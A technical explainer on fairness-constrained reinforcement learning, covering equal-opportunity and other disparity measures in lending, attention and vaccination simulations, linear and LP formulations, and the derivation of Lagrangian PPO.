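# Fairness constraints in reinforcement learning: Lagrangian PPO, equal-opportunity objectives and their cost in return

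## Repeated decisions, return and group fairness

Fairness constraints in reinforcement learning limit how differently a trained decision rule may treat groups of people. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, a rule for choosing actions that earn a high total reward over time. When the actions are decisions about people, such as granting loans or handing out vaccines, a rule trained only to maximize reward may serve one group much worse than another. Researchers who add a constraint to address this must then ask how much it reduces the total reward and whether training still works.

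The standard example is a bank that decides on one loan applicant after another. The bank sees each applicant's credit score and which of two groups they belong to, then approves or rejects the loan. People with higher scores repay more often. Repayment raises an applicant's score, default lowers it, and the same person may apply again later. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, by Lydia Liu and colleagues, makes the general point that machine learning usually works from a snapshot of a population, while consequential decisions change that population over time.

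### The bank as a reinforcement learning problem

The usual model for such a problem is a Markov decision process. The *state* $s$ is the situation at the moment of decision, here the applicant's score and group. Strictly, the state also includes the distribution of scores within each group, since that determines who applies next, but the bank normally sees only the applicant. The *action* $a$ is to approve or reject. The *reward* $r$ is the change in the bank's cash, which is positive if the borrower repays, negative if the borrower defaults, and zero after a rejection. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, including the effect of repayment on credit scores. The *policy* $\pi(a|s)$ is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state.

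The *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode, often discounted so that later rewards count less. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is usually a little below 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, a unit of profit a hundred loans from now counts for about 0.37 today. With a much lower $\gamma$ the bank would count the interest on a loan and ignore the better-qualified applicant whom repayment produces.

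The *value* $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onward under the policy, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the bank first takes action $a$ and then follows the policy. The *advantage*, $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$, measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state. Suppose approving an applicant leads to an expected return of 12, rejecting leads to 10, and the policy approves half the time. The value of the state is then 11, so approval has an advantage of +1 and rejection has −1.

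Many decision problems don't need all this. Reuel and Ma (2024) explain in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* that the simpler "bandit" problems have a single state, so the learner only has to find out which option gives the highest reward. Lending with feedback is not a bandit problem, because each choice changes later situations.

Policy-gradient methods train on the advantage. The program runs its current policy for a while, estimates the advantage of each action it took, and adjusts the network so that actions with positive advantage become more probable and actions with negative advantage less so. The estimates are noisy, and they hold only for policies close to the one that collected the data, so a single large step can ruin a good policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, deals with this by maximizing a clipped objective:

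$$J^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)}.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage, and $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. If the applicant above has an old approval probability of 0.5, an advantage of +1 and $\epsilon=0.2$, raising the probability to 0.6 raises both the ratio and the objective to 1.2. Raising it to 0.9 would give a ratio of 1.8, but the clipped term stays at 1.2, so the objective does not increase further. For an action with negative advantage, the gain stops once the ratio falls to 0.8. If an update has lowered the probability of a good action, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the gradient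 still pushes that probability back up. *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) describes clipping as removing the incentive for dramatic change. This is accurate, but clipping does not guarantee that changes stay small, because all states share the same weights and updates for other applicants can still push the ratio past its bounds.

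Nothing so far stops the bank from settling on a policy that is profitable and lopsided. A constrained Markov decision process, a framework that Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, adds a cost function $C(s,a)$ alongside the reward and a limit $d$ on the expected cumulative cost:

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d.$$

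A constraint is attractive because the designer can state the limit in units of cost without choosing an exchange rate between profit and fairness. Yu and colleagues object to penalty terms in the reward for this reason, since the chosen weight may build in a questionable trade-off. Costs also add up as rewards do, so the techniques that estimate a state's value can also estimate its expected future cost.

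The formulation constrains only the average cost, so a policy with an acceptable expected cost can still far exceed the limit in an unlucky episode. A stricter type of constraint keeps a risk measure under its limit at every step. Yu and colleagues add that algorithms for these problems are guaranteed to meet the constraint only in the long run of training, and that violations may still be frequent after a finite run. In *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024) point out a further problem for fairness, which is that the gap between two groups' acceptance rates is a difference of ratios rather than a sum of per-step costs.

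### Two definitions of fairness for a single round

For one round of decisions, write $\hat Y=1$ if the bank accepts an applicant, $Y=1$ if the applicant would repay, and $G$ for the applicant's group. Demographic parity requires that the bank accept every group at the same rate:

$$P[\hat Y=1\mid G=1]=P[\hat Y=1\mid G=2].$$

Equal opportunity, which Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed in 2016, looks only at people who would repay:

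$$P[\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,G=1]=P[\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,G=2].$$

Each side is the group's true positive rate, the number of accepted applicants who would repay divided by the number of all applicants who would repay. In both cases the disparity is the absolute difference between the groups, and a constraint usually allows a disparity up to a small tolerance $\omega$. The following example is a round of twenty applicants.

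| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10 | 10 |
| Would repay | 8 | 4 |
| Accepted, would repay | 6 | 3 |
| Accepted, would default | 1 | 1 |
| Acceptance rate | 7/10 = 70% | 4/10 = 40% |
| True positive rate | 6/8 = 75% | 3/4 = 75% |

This policy meets equal opportunity exactly and misses demographic parity by 30 percentage points. The bank could close that gap by accepting three more people from group 2, such as the one remaining person who would repay and two who would default. Both acceptance rates would then be 70%, but group 2's true positive rate would rise to 100%, against 75% for group 1.

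The conflict is hard to avoid when the share of members who would repay differs between groups. If a bank with perfect foresight never lends to anyone who would default, each group's acceptance rate equals its true positive rate times the share of the group that would repay. With shares of 80% and 40%, equal true positive rates make the first group's acceptance rate double the second's. Choosing between the definitions is partly a moral question. Under equal opportunity, the ability to repay is the proper basis for a loan, regardless of why that ability is rarer in one group.

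Checking either definition requires knowing who belongs to which group. In *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics*, Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues (2024) assume, as do many others in this field, that the algorithm can observe group membership and that membership stays constant during training. They also cite earlier findings that hiding group membership from the algorithm is largely ineffective. They use "demographic parity" to mean a requirement that groups have nearly equal expected returns, which coincides with equal acceptance rates only if the reward counts acceptances.

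### Three simulated worlds

Training an agent takes many decisions, a lot of them bad. The experiments in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) ran for 500,000 steps per agent. Researchers therefore train on simulated people, and three simulations recur, covering lending, attention allocation and vaccination. The first two come from *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google, who released them as open-source software. Srinivasan (2020) introduced that software to a wider audience in *ML-fairness-gym*. The vaccination simulation comes from *Fair treatment allocations in social networks* (2019), by Atwood, Srinivasan and colleagues. Yu and colleagues tested versions of PPO on all three, and Xu and colleagues reused them, making two harder. As late as 2024, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues called the D'Amour collection the only well-established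 benchmark in the area.

**Lending** simulates the bank example. At each step, the simulation picks one of the two groups at random and draws an applicant from that group's current distribution of scores, which run from 1 to 7 in the experiments of Yu and colleagues. Group 2 starts with a lower average score. The policy receives the applicant's score and group, then accepts or rejects the applicant. The reward is the change in the bank's cash. Repayment depends on the score through a fixed function that is the same for both groups. When a borrower repays, the simulation moves a small fixed share of the whole group from the borrower's score to a higher one, and after a default it moves that share to a lower one. It does not track individual borrowers over time. The fairness measure is the gap between the groups' true positive rates, calculated over all steps so far. A real bank could not compute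 this gap because it never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid, but the simulator draws that outcome for every applicant.

In **attention allocation**, an agency watches several sites for incidents. The state is the current incident rate at each site, and the action divides a fixed number of attention units among the sites. The number of incidents at each site is a Poisson draw with the site's rate as its mean, and the agency discovers at most one incident per unit of attention there. The original version has five sites, with starting rates of 8, 6, 4, 3 and 1.5, and only six units, so the agency misses most incidents at first. The reward is the number of incidents discovered minus a quarter of the number missed. Each unit of attention lowers a site's rate by 0.1 for the next step, and the rate at a site without attention rises by 0.1. For each site, the fairness measure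 divides total incidents discovered by total incidents that occurred, then takes the difference between the highest and lowest ratios.

Small changes make this task much harder. Yu and colleagues doubled the number of sites to ten but kept six attention units, so at least four sites get worse at every step. Xu and colleagues kept five sites, raised the attention units to 30, and made neglect raise incident rates far more than attention could lower them. At their fifth site, one neglected step adds 2 to the incident rate, while a unit of attention subtracts 0.04. Reversing one step of neglect there takes 50 units, more than the agency has per step.

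**Vaccination** takes place in a social network. The state records whether each person is susceptible, infected or recovered, and at each step the policy vaccinates one person or nobody. A susceptible person with $k$ infected neighbors catches the disease with probability $1-(1-\tau)^k$, where $\tau$ is the chance of transmission from one neighbor; with $\tau=0.5$, two infected neighbors mean a 75% risk. Infected people recover with a fixed probability per step. The vaccine moves a susceptible person to "recovered" and has no effect on people who are already infected or recovered. The reward is the share of the population that is not infected. Yu and colleagues ran this for 20 steps on the real friendship network of 34 members of a karate club, which an algorithm splits into two communities. In the version by Xu and colleagues, recovered people, including those who were vaccinated, become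 susceptible again with probability 0.2.

The fairness measure here is the gap between communities in vaccinations given per new infection. Unlike a true positive rate, this ratio can exceed 1, and it measures treatment relative to need rather than how ill each community ends up. Atwood and colleagues focused on how ill people end up, and showed that distributing treatment evenly does not produce even outcomes, because some positions in a network are riskier than others. In one of their examples, there is a single dose for a chain of 11 people. If the dose must be given before anyone falls ill, no strategy can equalize everyone's expected burden, even a randomized one. A strategy that waits to see who falls ill first can equalize it, but the average burden is then higher than under the best unconstrained strategy. In a single round of lending, by contrast, some randomized rule can always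 equalize opportunity.

According to VentureBeat, the Google team cautioned that these environments are not especially realistic and that the best policies in them may not carry over to real life. Some newer work draws more on real data. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* includes a school admission task modeled on a Brazilian national exam, in which a model fitted to real records, with 126 features per student, gives the chance of passing. However, the methods in the following sections are known mostly for their results on the three toy problems.

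### Why fair rounds can add up to unfair treatment

It would be convenient if a bank could impose equal opportunity on each round and forget about time. Simple arithmetic already rules this out. Suppose the bank is cautious in one round and generous in the next, and treats qualified applicants from both groups alike each time:

| Accepted, out of those who would repay | Round 1 | Round 2 | Both rounds |
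|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 68 of 120 (57%) |
| Group 2 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 100 of 120 (83%) |

The disparity is zero in each round but about 27 points (32 out of 120) over all rounds combined, because most of group 1's qualified applicants applied when the bank was cautious. This effect is called Simpson's paradox. Srinivasan reports it in the lending simulation, where a lender that equalized true positive rates at every step did not equalize them over the whole run.

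The arithmetic would be a problem even if loans had no effect on borrowers, and feedback adds a different one. In the same simulation, the equal-opportunity lender sometimes used a lower score threshold for group 2 than a purely profit-seeking lender would have. Some of the extra borrowers defaulted, which lowered group 2's scores and left a wider credit gap between the groups than under the profit-seeking lender. Group 2 also received many more loans, so whether the constraint helped or hurt the group depends on whether one counts loans or credit scores, and the simulation's results don't show which measure is right. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) surveys many results of this kind and gives an example from policing, where sending more officers to an area produces more reported incidents, which then seem to justify sending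 more officers.

A policy that reaches a fair outcome may not maintain it. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) analyzes a deliberately simple model of two groups in which chance plays a large part. When neither group has an advantage, chance alone separates them temporarily. When one group gets a very small advantage through its network of contacts, the separation can become permanent. Under these conditions, a bank that achieves demographic parity one year can see the gap reopen later without having changed its policy.

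## Writing equal opportunity as an objective over time

Checking equal opportunity in a single round takes one division per group. Over thousands of rounds, a designer must decide what to add up, when to divide, and whether every step must be fair or only the whole run. Depending on these choices, the same policy can count as perfectly fair or almost maximally unfair. They also determine which training methods can enforce the constraint, because standard constrained methods require a cost that adds up step by step.

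For group $g$ at step $t$, let $D_{g,t}$ be the number of applicants who would repay and $S_{g,t}$ be the number of those whom the bank accepts. Xu and colleagues call these demand and supply. The group's true positive rate at that step is $S_{g,t}/D_{g,t}$.

### Four ways to measure disparity over time

The most direct approach repeats the single-round definition at every step. Write $\Delta_t$ for the difference between the groups at step $t$:

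$$\Delta_t=P_\pi[\hat Y_t=1\mid Y_t=1,G=1]-P_\pi[\hat Y_t=1\mid Y_t=1,G=2],\qquad |\Delta_t|\le\omega\ \text{ for every } t.$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2022) maximizes total return under this condition. The probabilities cover all the ways an episode could unfold, so one run is not enough to tell whether a policy meets the limit. In the lending simulation, one person applies per step, so a group's observed rate at that step can only be 0, 1 or undefined. Deng and colleagues pool data from many people and episodes and allow a tolerance that shrinks as the data accumulate. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* uses the same limit and pairs it with long-run return because a policy can steer the population toward states in which fairness reduces return less.

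A looser option limits the discounted sum of the per-step disparities:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t|\Delta_t|\le\omega.$$

The tolerance now applies to a discounted sum of absolute gaps, so its scale differs from that of a per-step tolerance. With $\gamma=0.99$, a constant gap of 5 percentage points adds up to $0.05/(1-0.99)=5$. A large gap at one step is acceptable if the gaps at other steps are small, and a gap far in the future hardly counts. Some researchers square the gaps instead of taking absolute values. Others keep the sign, so a gap in favor of one group can cancel a later gap in favor of the other.

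Replacing the discount with a fixed number of steps creates a different loophole. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) points out that an algorithm can act fairly until the last decision that is counted, then act with bias. Requiring equal rates only in the limit of infinitely many decisions doesn't solve the problem either, since the rates may converge too slowly to help anyone.

Xu and colleagues add up first and divide afterwards. Their measure is a ratio of totals:

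$$\left|\frac{\eta^S_1(\pi)}{\eta^D_1(\pi)}-\frac{\eta^S_2(\pi)}{\eta^D_2(\pi)}\right|\le\omega,\qquad \eta^S_g(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^tS_{g,t}\Big],\quad \eta^D_g(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^tD_{g,t}\Big].$$

With more than two groups, the disparity is the highest ratio minus the lowest. Other definitions of supply and demand give other fairness measures. For demographic parity, demand is all applicants and supply is accepted applicants. In attention allocation, demand is the incidents that occur and supply is the incidents the agency discovers. Equalized odds, a stricter criterion, needs two ratios per group, one for people who would repay and one for people who would default.

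Return parity does not divide at all. Chi, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*, give each group its own decision process. The two processes share states and actions but may differ in starting points, transitions and rewards. Return parity requires nearly equal expected returns:

$$|J_1(\pi_1)-J_2(\pi_2)|\le\omega,$$

where $J_g(\pi_g)$ is the expected return from group $g$ under the policy for that group. What this means depends on the reward. In a recommender system the reward could be user satisfaction, and return parity would then ask for similar long-run satisfaction in both groups.

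Like demographic parity, return parity can conflict with equal opportunity when fewer members of one group would repay a loan. Suppose a bank receives a reward of 1 for each accepted applicant who would repay. If one group has 80 such applicants and the other has 40, accepting 75% of them in each group satisfies equal opportunity but gives returns of 60 and 30. Even if the bank accepted all 40 in the second group, it could equalize the returns only by rejecting more applicants in the first group who would repay.

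Sometimes no policy can close the gap in return between two groups. Chi and colleagues describe a process with two states in which no action moves anyone between them. One state gives a constant reward per step and the other gives nothing. If one group starts in each state, then with a reward of 1 per step and $\gamma=0.99$ their returns are 100 and 0 under every policy.

A few researchers measure the groups' condition instead of the decisions about them. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang (2026) limit the gap between the groups' average scores after the decisions take effect, which pushes the bank to invest in the group with lower scores.

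### One loan, moved by one step

An example from Xu and colleagues shows how far these measures can diverge. A bank serves blue and red applicants over two steps. It approves 0 of 1 blue applicants and 0 of 100 red ones at the first step, then 100 of 100 blue applicants and 1 of 1 red at the second. Suppose everyone would repay, so acceptance rates equal true positive rates.

Both groups have a rate of 0% at the first step and 100% at the second, so every measure built from per-step differences is zero. Over both steps, however, the bank approved 100 of 101 blue applicants and 1 of 101 red ones, so the overall rates differ by $99/101$, or about 98 percentage points.

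If the single red approval comes at the first step instead, red applicants get 1 of 100 loans and then 0 of 1, while nothing changes for blue applicants. The per-step differences, blue minus red, become $0/1-1/100=-0.01$ and $100/100-0/1=1$. (Xu and colleagues misprint the last fraction as 1/0 in one version of this sum.) The following table gives each measure without discounting.

| Measure | Red's loan at step 2 | Red's loan at step 1 |
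|---|---|---|
| Largest per-step gap | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of signed gaps | 0 | 0.99 |
| Sum of absolute gaps | 0 | 1.01 |
| Sum of squared gaps | 0 | 1.0001 |
| Difference in ratios of totals | 99/101 | 99/101 |
| Difference in total loans | 99 | 99 |

In both cases one red applicant out of 101 gets a loan, but the per-step measures jump from zero to about 1 because they divide by the number of red applicants at each step. Each red applicant in the crowded first step counts for 1/100 of that step's rate, while the only red applicant in the second step counts for all of it. A bank that minimizes a per-step measure would therefore give the loan to whoever applies when few others do. Xu and colleagues call this temporal discrimination because it treats members of the same group differently depending on when they apply.

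The ratio of totals avoids this problem because it ignores timing, which can also be a weakness. Suppose a bank sees 100 good borrowers from each group every year. In the first year it accepts all of them from group 1 and none from group 2, and in the second year it does the reverse. Each group's total is 100 acceptances out of 200, so the measured disparity is zero, although a per-step limit would reject this policy. If the same people apply in both years, the policy may be tolerable, since everyone ends up with one loan. If they are different people, the bank has rejected half of each group because of the year they applied.

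Averaging over episodes can also hide unfairness. The definition divides expected supply by expected demand, so if a bank tossed a coin at the start of each episode to choose which group to favor, the groups' expected ratios would be equal even though every episode favored one group.

A policy can also change the ratio by changing its denominator. Suppose one community receives 6 vaccinations and has 3 new infections, while another receives 4 and has 4. The ratios are 2 and 1. Three more infections in the first community would lower its ratio to 1 and make the outcome perfectly fair by this measure. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure mainly concerns the ratio and not demand itself, and they suggest adding terms to the objective that keep demand from becoming too large or, for qualified borrowers, too small.

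The ratio of totals is the more sensible of the two measures for lending, because the number of applicants varies and the complaint is about who gets loans overall. The simulations described earlier also use it to evaluate trained policies, but it is harder to train on.

### Why the ratio of totals is not a cumulative cost

In a constrained Markov decision process, each decision has a cost $C(s,a)$, and the expected future cost obeys a simple recursion, the Bellman equation:

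$$V_C^\pi(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\Big[C(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V_C^\pi(s')\Big].$$

The cost from the current state onward is the immediate cost plus the discounted cost from the next state onward. Earlier events matter only through their effect on the current state. PPO and similar methods rely on this recursion when they estimate advantages.

The effect of one decision on a ratio of totals depends on the totals so far. If a bank has accepted 1 of 2 good borrowers from a group, accepting the next good borrower raises the rate from 50% to 67%. If it has accepted 50 of 100, the same decision raises the rate to only about 50.5%. No fixed number $C(s,a)$ can represent this effect, because the same action on an identical applicant changes the rate by different amounts.

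The expected totals $\eta^S_g$ and $\eta^D_g$ are each ordinary cumulative sums, and each has its own Bellman equation. Trouble starts with the division. Multiplying out the denominators in the constraint gives, for one direction of the gap,

$$\eta^S_1\eta^D_2-\eta^S_2\eta^D_1\le\omega\,\eta^D_1\eta^D_2,$$

which contains products of totals, all of which depend on the policy. Deng and colleagues run into similar products even within a single step, where equal opportunity leads to a class of optimization problems that is hard to solve in general. Xu and colleagues differentiate the ratio directly and train on the result as a penalty.

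Feedback in the lending simulation makes the denominators a problem, because the policy affects demand as well as supply. If the bank's decisions had no effect on how many people would repay, $\eta^D_1$ and $\eta^D_2$ would be constants. Each acceptance of a good borrower would then add $1/\eta^D_1$ to the difference for group 1 or subtract $1/\eta^D_2$ from it for group 2, and the signed disparity would be an ordinary cumulative cost.

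### A linear version with a fixed target

The division disappears if the designer compares each group with a fixed target instead of with the other group. Let $c$ be a target true positive rate, such as 0.75. As long as a group has some qualified applicants, multiplying by its demand gives

$$\frac{\eta^S_g(\pi)}{\eta^D_g(\pi)}\ge c\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \eta^S_g(\pi)-c\,\eta^D_g(\pi)\ge 0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(S_{g,t}-c\,D_{g,t}\big)\Big]\ge 0.$$

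The last expression is a sum over steps, so it fits a constrained Markov decision process with cost $cD_{g,t}-S_{g,t}$ and limit $d=0$. With $c=0.75$, rejecting a member of the group who would repay has cost 0.75, and accepting one has cost $-0.25$. All other decisions have cost 0. Three acceptances offset one rejection, so the total is zero when the bank accepts 75% of the group's members who would repay. In the earlier example of twenty applicants, the bank accepted 6 of 8 good borrowers from group 1, for a total cost of $2\times0.75-6\times0.25=0$.

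A minimum rate alone does not keep the groups close together. Both rates could be above 75% with one group at 76% and the other at 100%. To bound the gap, the designer adds an upper limit and keeps both groups within half the tolerance of the target:

$$c-\frac{\omega}{2}\ \le\ \frac{\eta^S_g(\pi)}{\eta^D_g(\pi)}\ \le\ c+\frac{\omega}{2}\qquad\text{for } g=1,2.$$

If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two rates, then

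$$|q_1-q_2|\le|q_1-c|+|c-q_2|\le\frac{\omega}{2}+\frac{\omega}{2}=\omega.$$

Each of the four inequalities becomes a cumulative cost as before, with $c-\omega/2$ or $c+\omega/2$ in place of $c$. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* also splits its tolerance in half, but uses one half for the disparity that the bank can measure and the other for errors in the bank's guesses about outcomes it never sees.

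The new constraint allows fewer policies. With $c=0.75$ and $\omega=0.1$, both rates must be between 70% and 80%. A policy with rates of 84% and 88% meets the original constraint, since the gap is only 4 points, but violates the new one. If that policy is the most profitable fair one, the bank loses return for no gain in equality, and good borrowers from both groups lose loans. If the target is too high, the bank must instead approve more risky applicants to reach it.

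Trying several targets $c$ recovers most of the policies that a single target rules out. Any two rates within $\omega$ of each other are within $\omega/2$ of their midpoint, so every policy that meets the original constraint is allowed by some $c$. With targets spaced $h$ apart, the search covers every policy whose gap is at most $\omega-h$. For $\omega=0.1$ and $h=0.02$, that means every policy with a gap of up to 8 percentage points, and covering all rates from 0 to 100% takes 50 training runs. Letting the algorithm adjust $c$ during training would take fewer runs, but the constraint would again contain a product of two changing quantities, $c$ and the demand.

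Fixing a target also rules out a degenerate solution in which the bank rejects everyone. That policy satisfies equal opportunity because the true positive rate is zero in both groups, but it falls outside any target band above zero.

The expression $\eta^S_g-c\,\eta^D_g$ equals the group's demand times its distance from the target. A shortfall of 10 percentage points gives a violation of 80 in a group with 800 good borrowers and 10 in a group with 100. A training method that responds in proportion to the violation will respond eight times as strongly to the larger group unless the designer rescales the constraints.

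### When a fair policy has to toss a coin

Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, reach a linear constraint by another route. They follow individuals over time and separate the bank's reward from an individual reward $\rho(s,a)$, which is 1 when the person gets a loan offer and 0 otherwise. Equal opportunity then concerns the average individual reward of people who are qualified at the start:

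$$\rho_g(\pi)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\rho(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,G=g,\ Y_0=1\Big],\qquad |\rho_1(\pi)-\rho_2(\pi)|\le\omega.$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ turns the discounted sum into a weighted average between 0 and 1. Dropping the condition $Y_0=1$ gives their version of demographic parity. Apart from the factor $1-\gamma$, this is return parity applied to individual rewards.

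$Y_0$ is creditworthiness at the start, so the measure still counts a person who was creditworthy then but lost that status after repeated rejections. This closes a loophole in the ratio of totals, which drops such a person from demand. However, the measure ignores anyone who becomes creditworthy later, including people whom the bank's own loans helped.

Xu and colleagues list this definition among those that divide before adding up, which leaves it open to temporal discrimination. The criticism carries little weight in the model that Wen and colleagues use, because the same people are present at every step. The size of each group therefore never changes, and averaging the per-step rates gives the same result as dividing the discounted totals. The blue and red example depends on a group growing or shrinking a hundredfold between steps.

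In an ordinary Markov decision process, at least one optimal policy always picks the same action in a given state. Wen and colleagues prove that a fairness constraint can make randomizing necessary, and that sometimes no fair policy exists at all. Their proof uses a small example with $\gamma=1/2$. Members of the majority receive nothing at the first step and a benefit of 1 at every later step, whatever the decision-maker does, so their weighted average is 1/2. For members of the minority, the benefit depends only on the first action. One action gives 0 forever, and the other gives nothing at the first step and 2 at every later step. Their average is therefore either 0 or 1, and both are 1/2 away from the majority's. Tossing a fair coin for each minority member gives an expected average of 1/2, which matches the majority's.

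If the better path also gives a reward of 0, no policy can raise the minority's average above zero, and no tolerance below 1/2 can be met. The coin toss is fair only to the group as a whole, since half of the minority members do better than the majority and half do worse. The result also affects the choice of algorithm, because a method that always takes the action with the highest estimated value cannot choose between actions at random.

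Lending is an easier case. Wen and colleagues show that a fair policy always exists when the individual reward depends only on the action, because the bank can ignore all information about applicants and approve everyone with the same probability. This also satisfies the target band, since approving everyone with probability $c$ gives each group a true positive rate of $c$. Such a policy may be very unprofitable, so for loans the question is how much profit the bank must give up to be fair.

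To find the best fair policy, Wen and colleagues solve a linear program, an optimization problem in which the objective and all constraints are linear. The unknowns are not the policy's probabilities but the discounted frequencies $x(s,a)\ge0$ with which the bank meets state $s$ and takes action $a$:

$$\max_x\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a x(s',a)=(1-\gamma)P_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)P(s'|s,a)\ \text{ for every } s'.$$

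Here $P_0$ is the distribution of starting states. The equations ensure that people can be in a state only if they started there or moved there. For demographic parity, the fairness constraint is

$$\Big|\frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{s\in\text{group }1}\sum_a x(s,a)\rho(s,a)-\frac{1}{p_2}\sum_{s\in\text{group }2}\sum_a x(s,a)\rho(s,a)\Big|\le\omega,$$

where $p_g$ is the group's share of the population. This share is a constant because nobody changes groups, so the constraint is linear in $x$. Equal opportunity works in the same way if the state records who was qualified at the start. The solution gives the policy $\pi(a|s)=x(s,a)/\sum_{a'}x(s,a')$, which may be random. The program finds the best fair policy whenever one exists, in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. It needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities.

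For larger problems, they use a search that is not guaranteed to find the best policy. The algorithm draws many candidate policies at random and simulates each one to estimate its return and disparity. While too few candidates meet the constraint, it keeps those with the smallest disparity. Once enough do, it keeps those that meet it and have the highest return. It then draws new candidates near the ones it kept and repeats. To allow for sampling error, the search uses a disparity limit slightly below $\omega$.

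They tested this search on a loan simulation based partly on American credit-score data. Each rejection lowers an applicant's estimated chance of repaying later loans, and the bank has less information about minority applicants. The comparison includes a policy without a fairness constraint, an "optimistic" one that assumes decisions never change the population, and a "conservative" one that ignores applicants' states. The tolerance was 0.1.

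| Policy | Bank's reward, demographic parity | Disparity, demographic parity | Bank's reward, equal opportunity | Disparity, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 10.43 | 0.42 | 10.43 | 0.37 |
| Optimistic | 10.41 | 0.14 | 10.43 | 0.11 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10.40 | 0.10 | 10.43 | 0.10 |
| Conservative | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 | 0 |

Demographic parity reduced the bank's reward by about 0.3%, while equal opportunity left it essentially unchanged. Planning for feedback mattered under demographic parity, where the optimistic policy missed the tolerance by 0.04, but hardly mattered under equal opportunity, where it missed by 0.01. These figures depend on how strongly a rejection harms an applicant and how much less the bank knows about minorities. Wen and colleagues set both by hand because the credit data did not follow people over time.

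## Lagrangian PPO step by step

Lagrangian PPO adds the fairness constraint to the reward with an adjustable weight, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, and trains an ordinary PPO policy on the result. A linear program can find the best fair policy, but only if the states are few enough to list and the transition probabilities are known. Lagrangian PPO works without either condition, but it doesn't guarantee that the final policy is the best fair one, or fair at all. The method comes from research on safe robots and is usually credited to *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019). *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, still includes it as a baseline.

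### From a constraint to a price

The constrained problem is to maximize the return $J(\pi)$ subject to $J_C(\pi)\le d$, where $J_C$ is the expected cumulative cost. Its Lagrangian subtracts $\lambda$ for every unit of cost above the limit:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge0.$$

Suppose the bank picks a policy and an opponent then picks $\lambda$ to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can raise $\lambda$ indefinitely and drive $L$ to minus infinity. If the policy meets the limit, the opponent's best choice is $\lambda=0$, and $L$ is then just the return. The bank therefore does best by choosing the policy with the highest return among those that meet the limit, so $\max_\pi\min_\lambda L$ is equivalent to the original problem.

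Lagrangian PPO works on the problem with the order reversed:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \max_\pi\ L(\pi,\lambda).$$

This order is convenient because the inner problem, with $\lambda$ held fixed, is ordinary reinforcement learning. Return and cost are both sums over steps, so

$$J(\pi)-\lambda J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r_t-\lambda C_t\big)\Big],$$

and the leftover term $\lambda d$ does not depend on the policy. The bank just trains on the reward $r-\lambda C$. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, interpret $\lambda$ as the price of violating the constraint.

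Let $g(\lambda)$ be the highest value of $L$ that any policy reaches at a given $\lambda$. It is never below the return of the best policy that meets the limit, because that policy is one of the candidates and its penalty term is zero or a bonus. The outer minimization therefore looks for the lowest of these upper bounds. The slope of $g$ is $d-J_C$, evaluated at the policy that is best for the current $\lambda$. Moving downhill means raising $\lambda$ when cost is above the limit and lowering it when cost is below:

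$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size.

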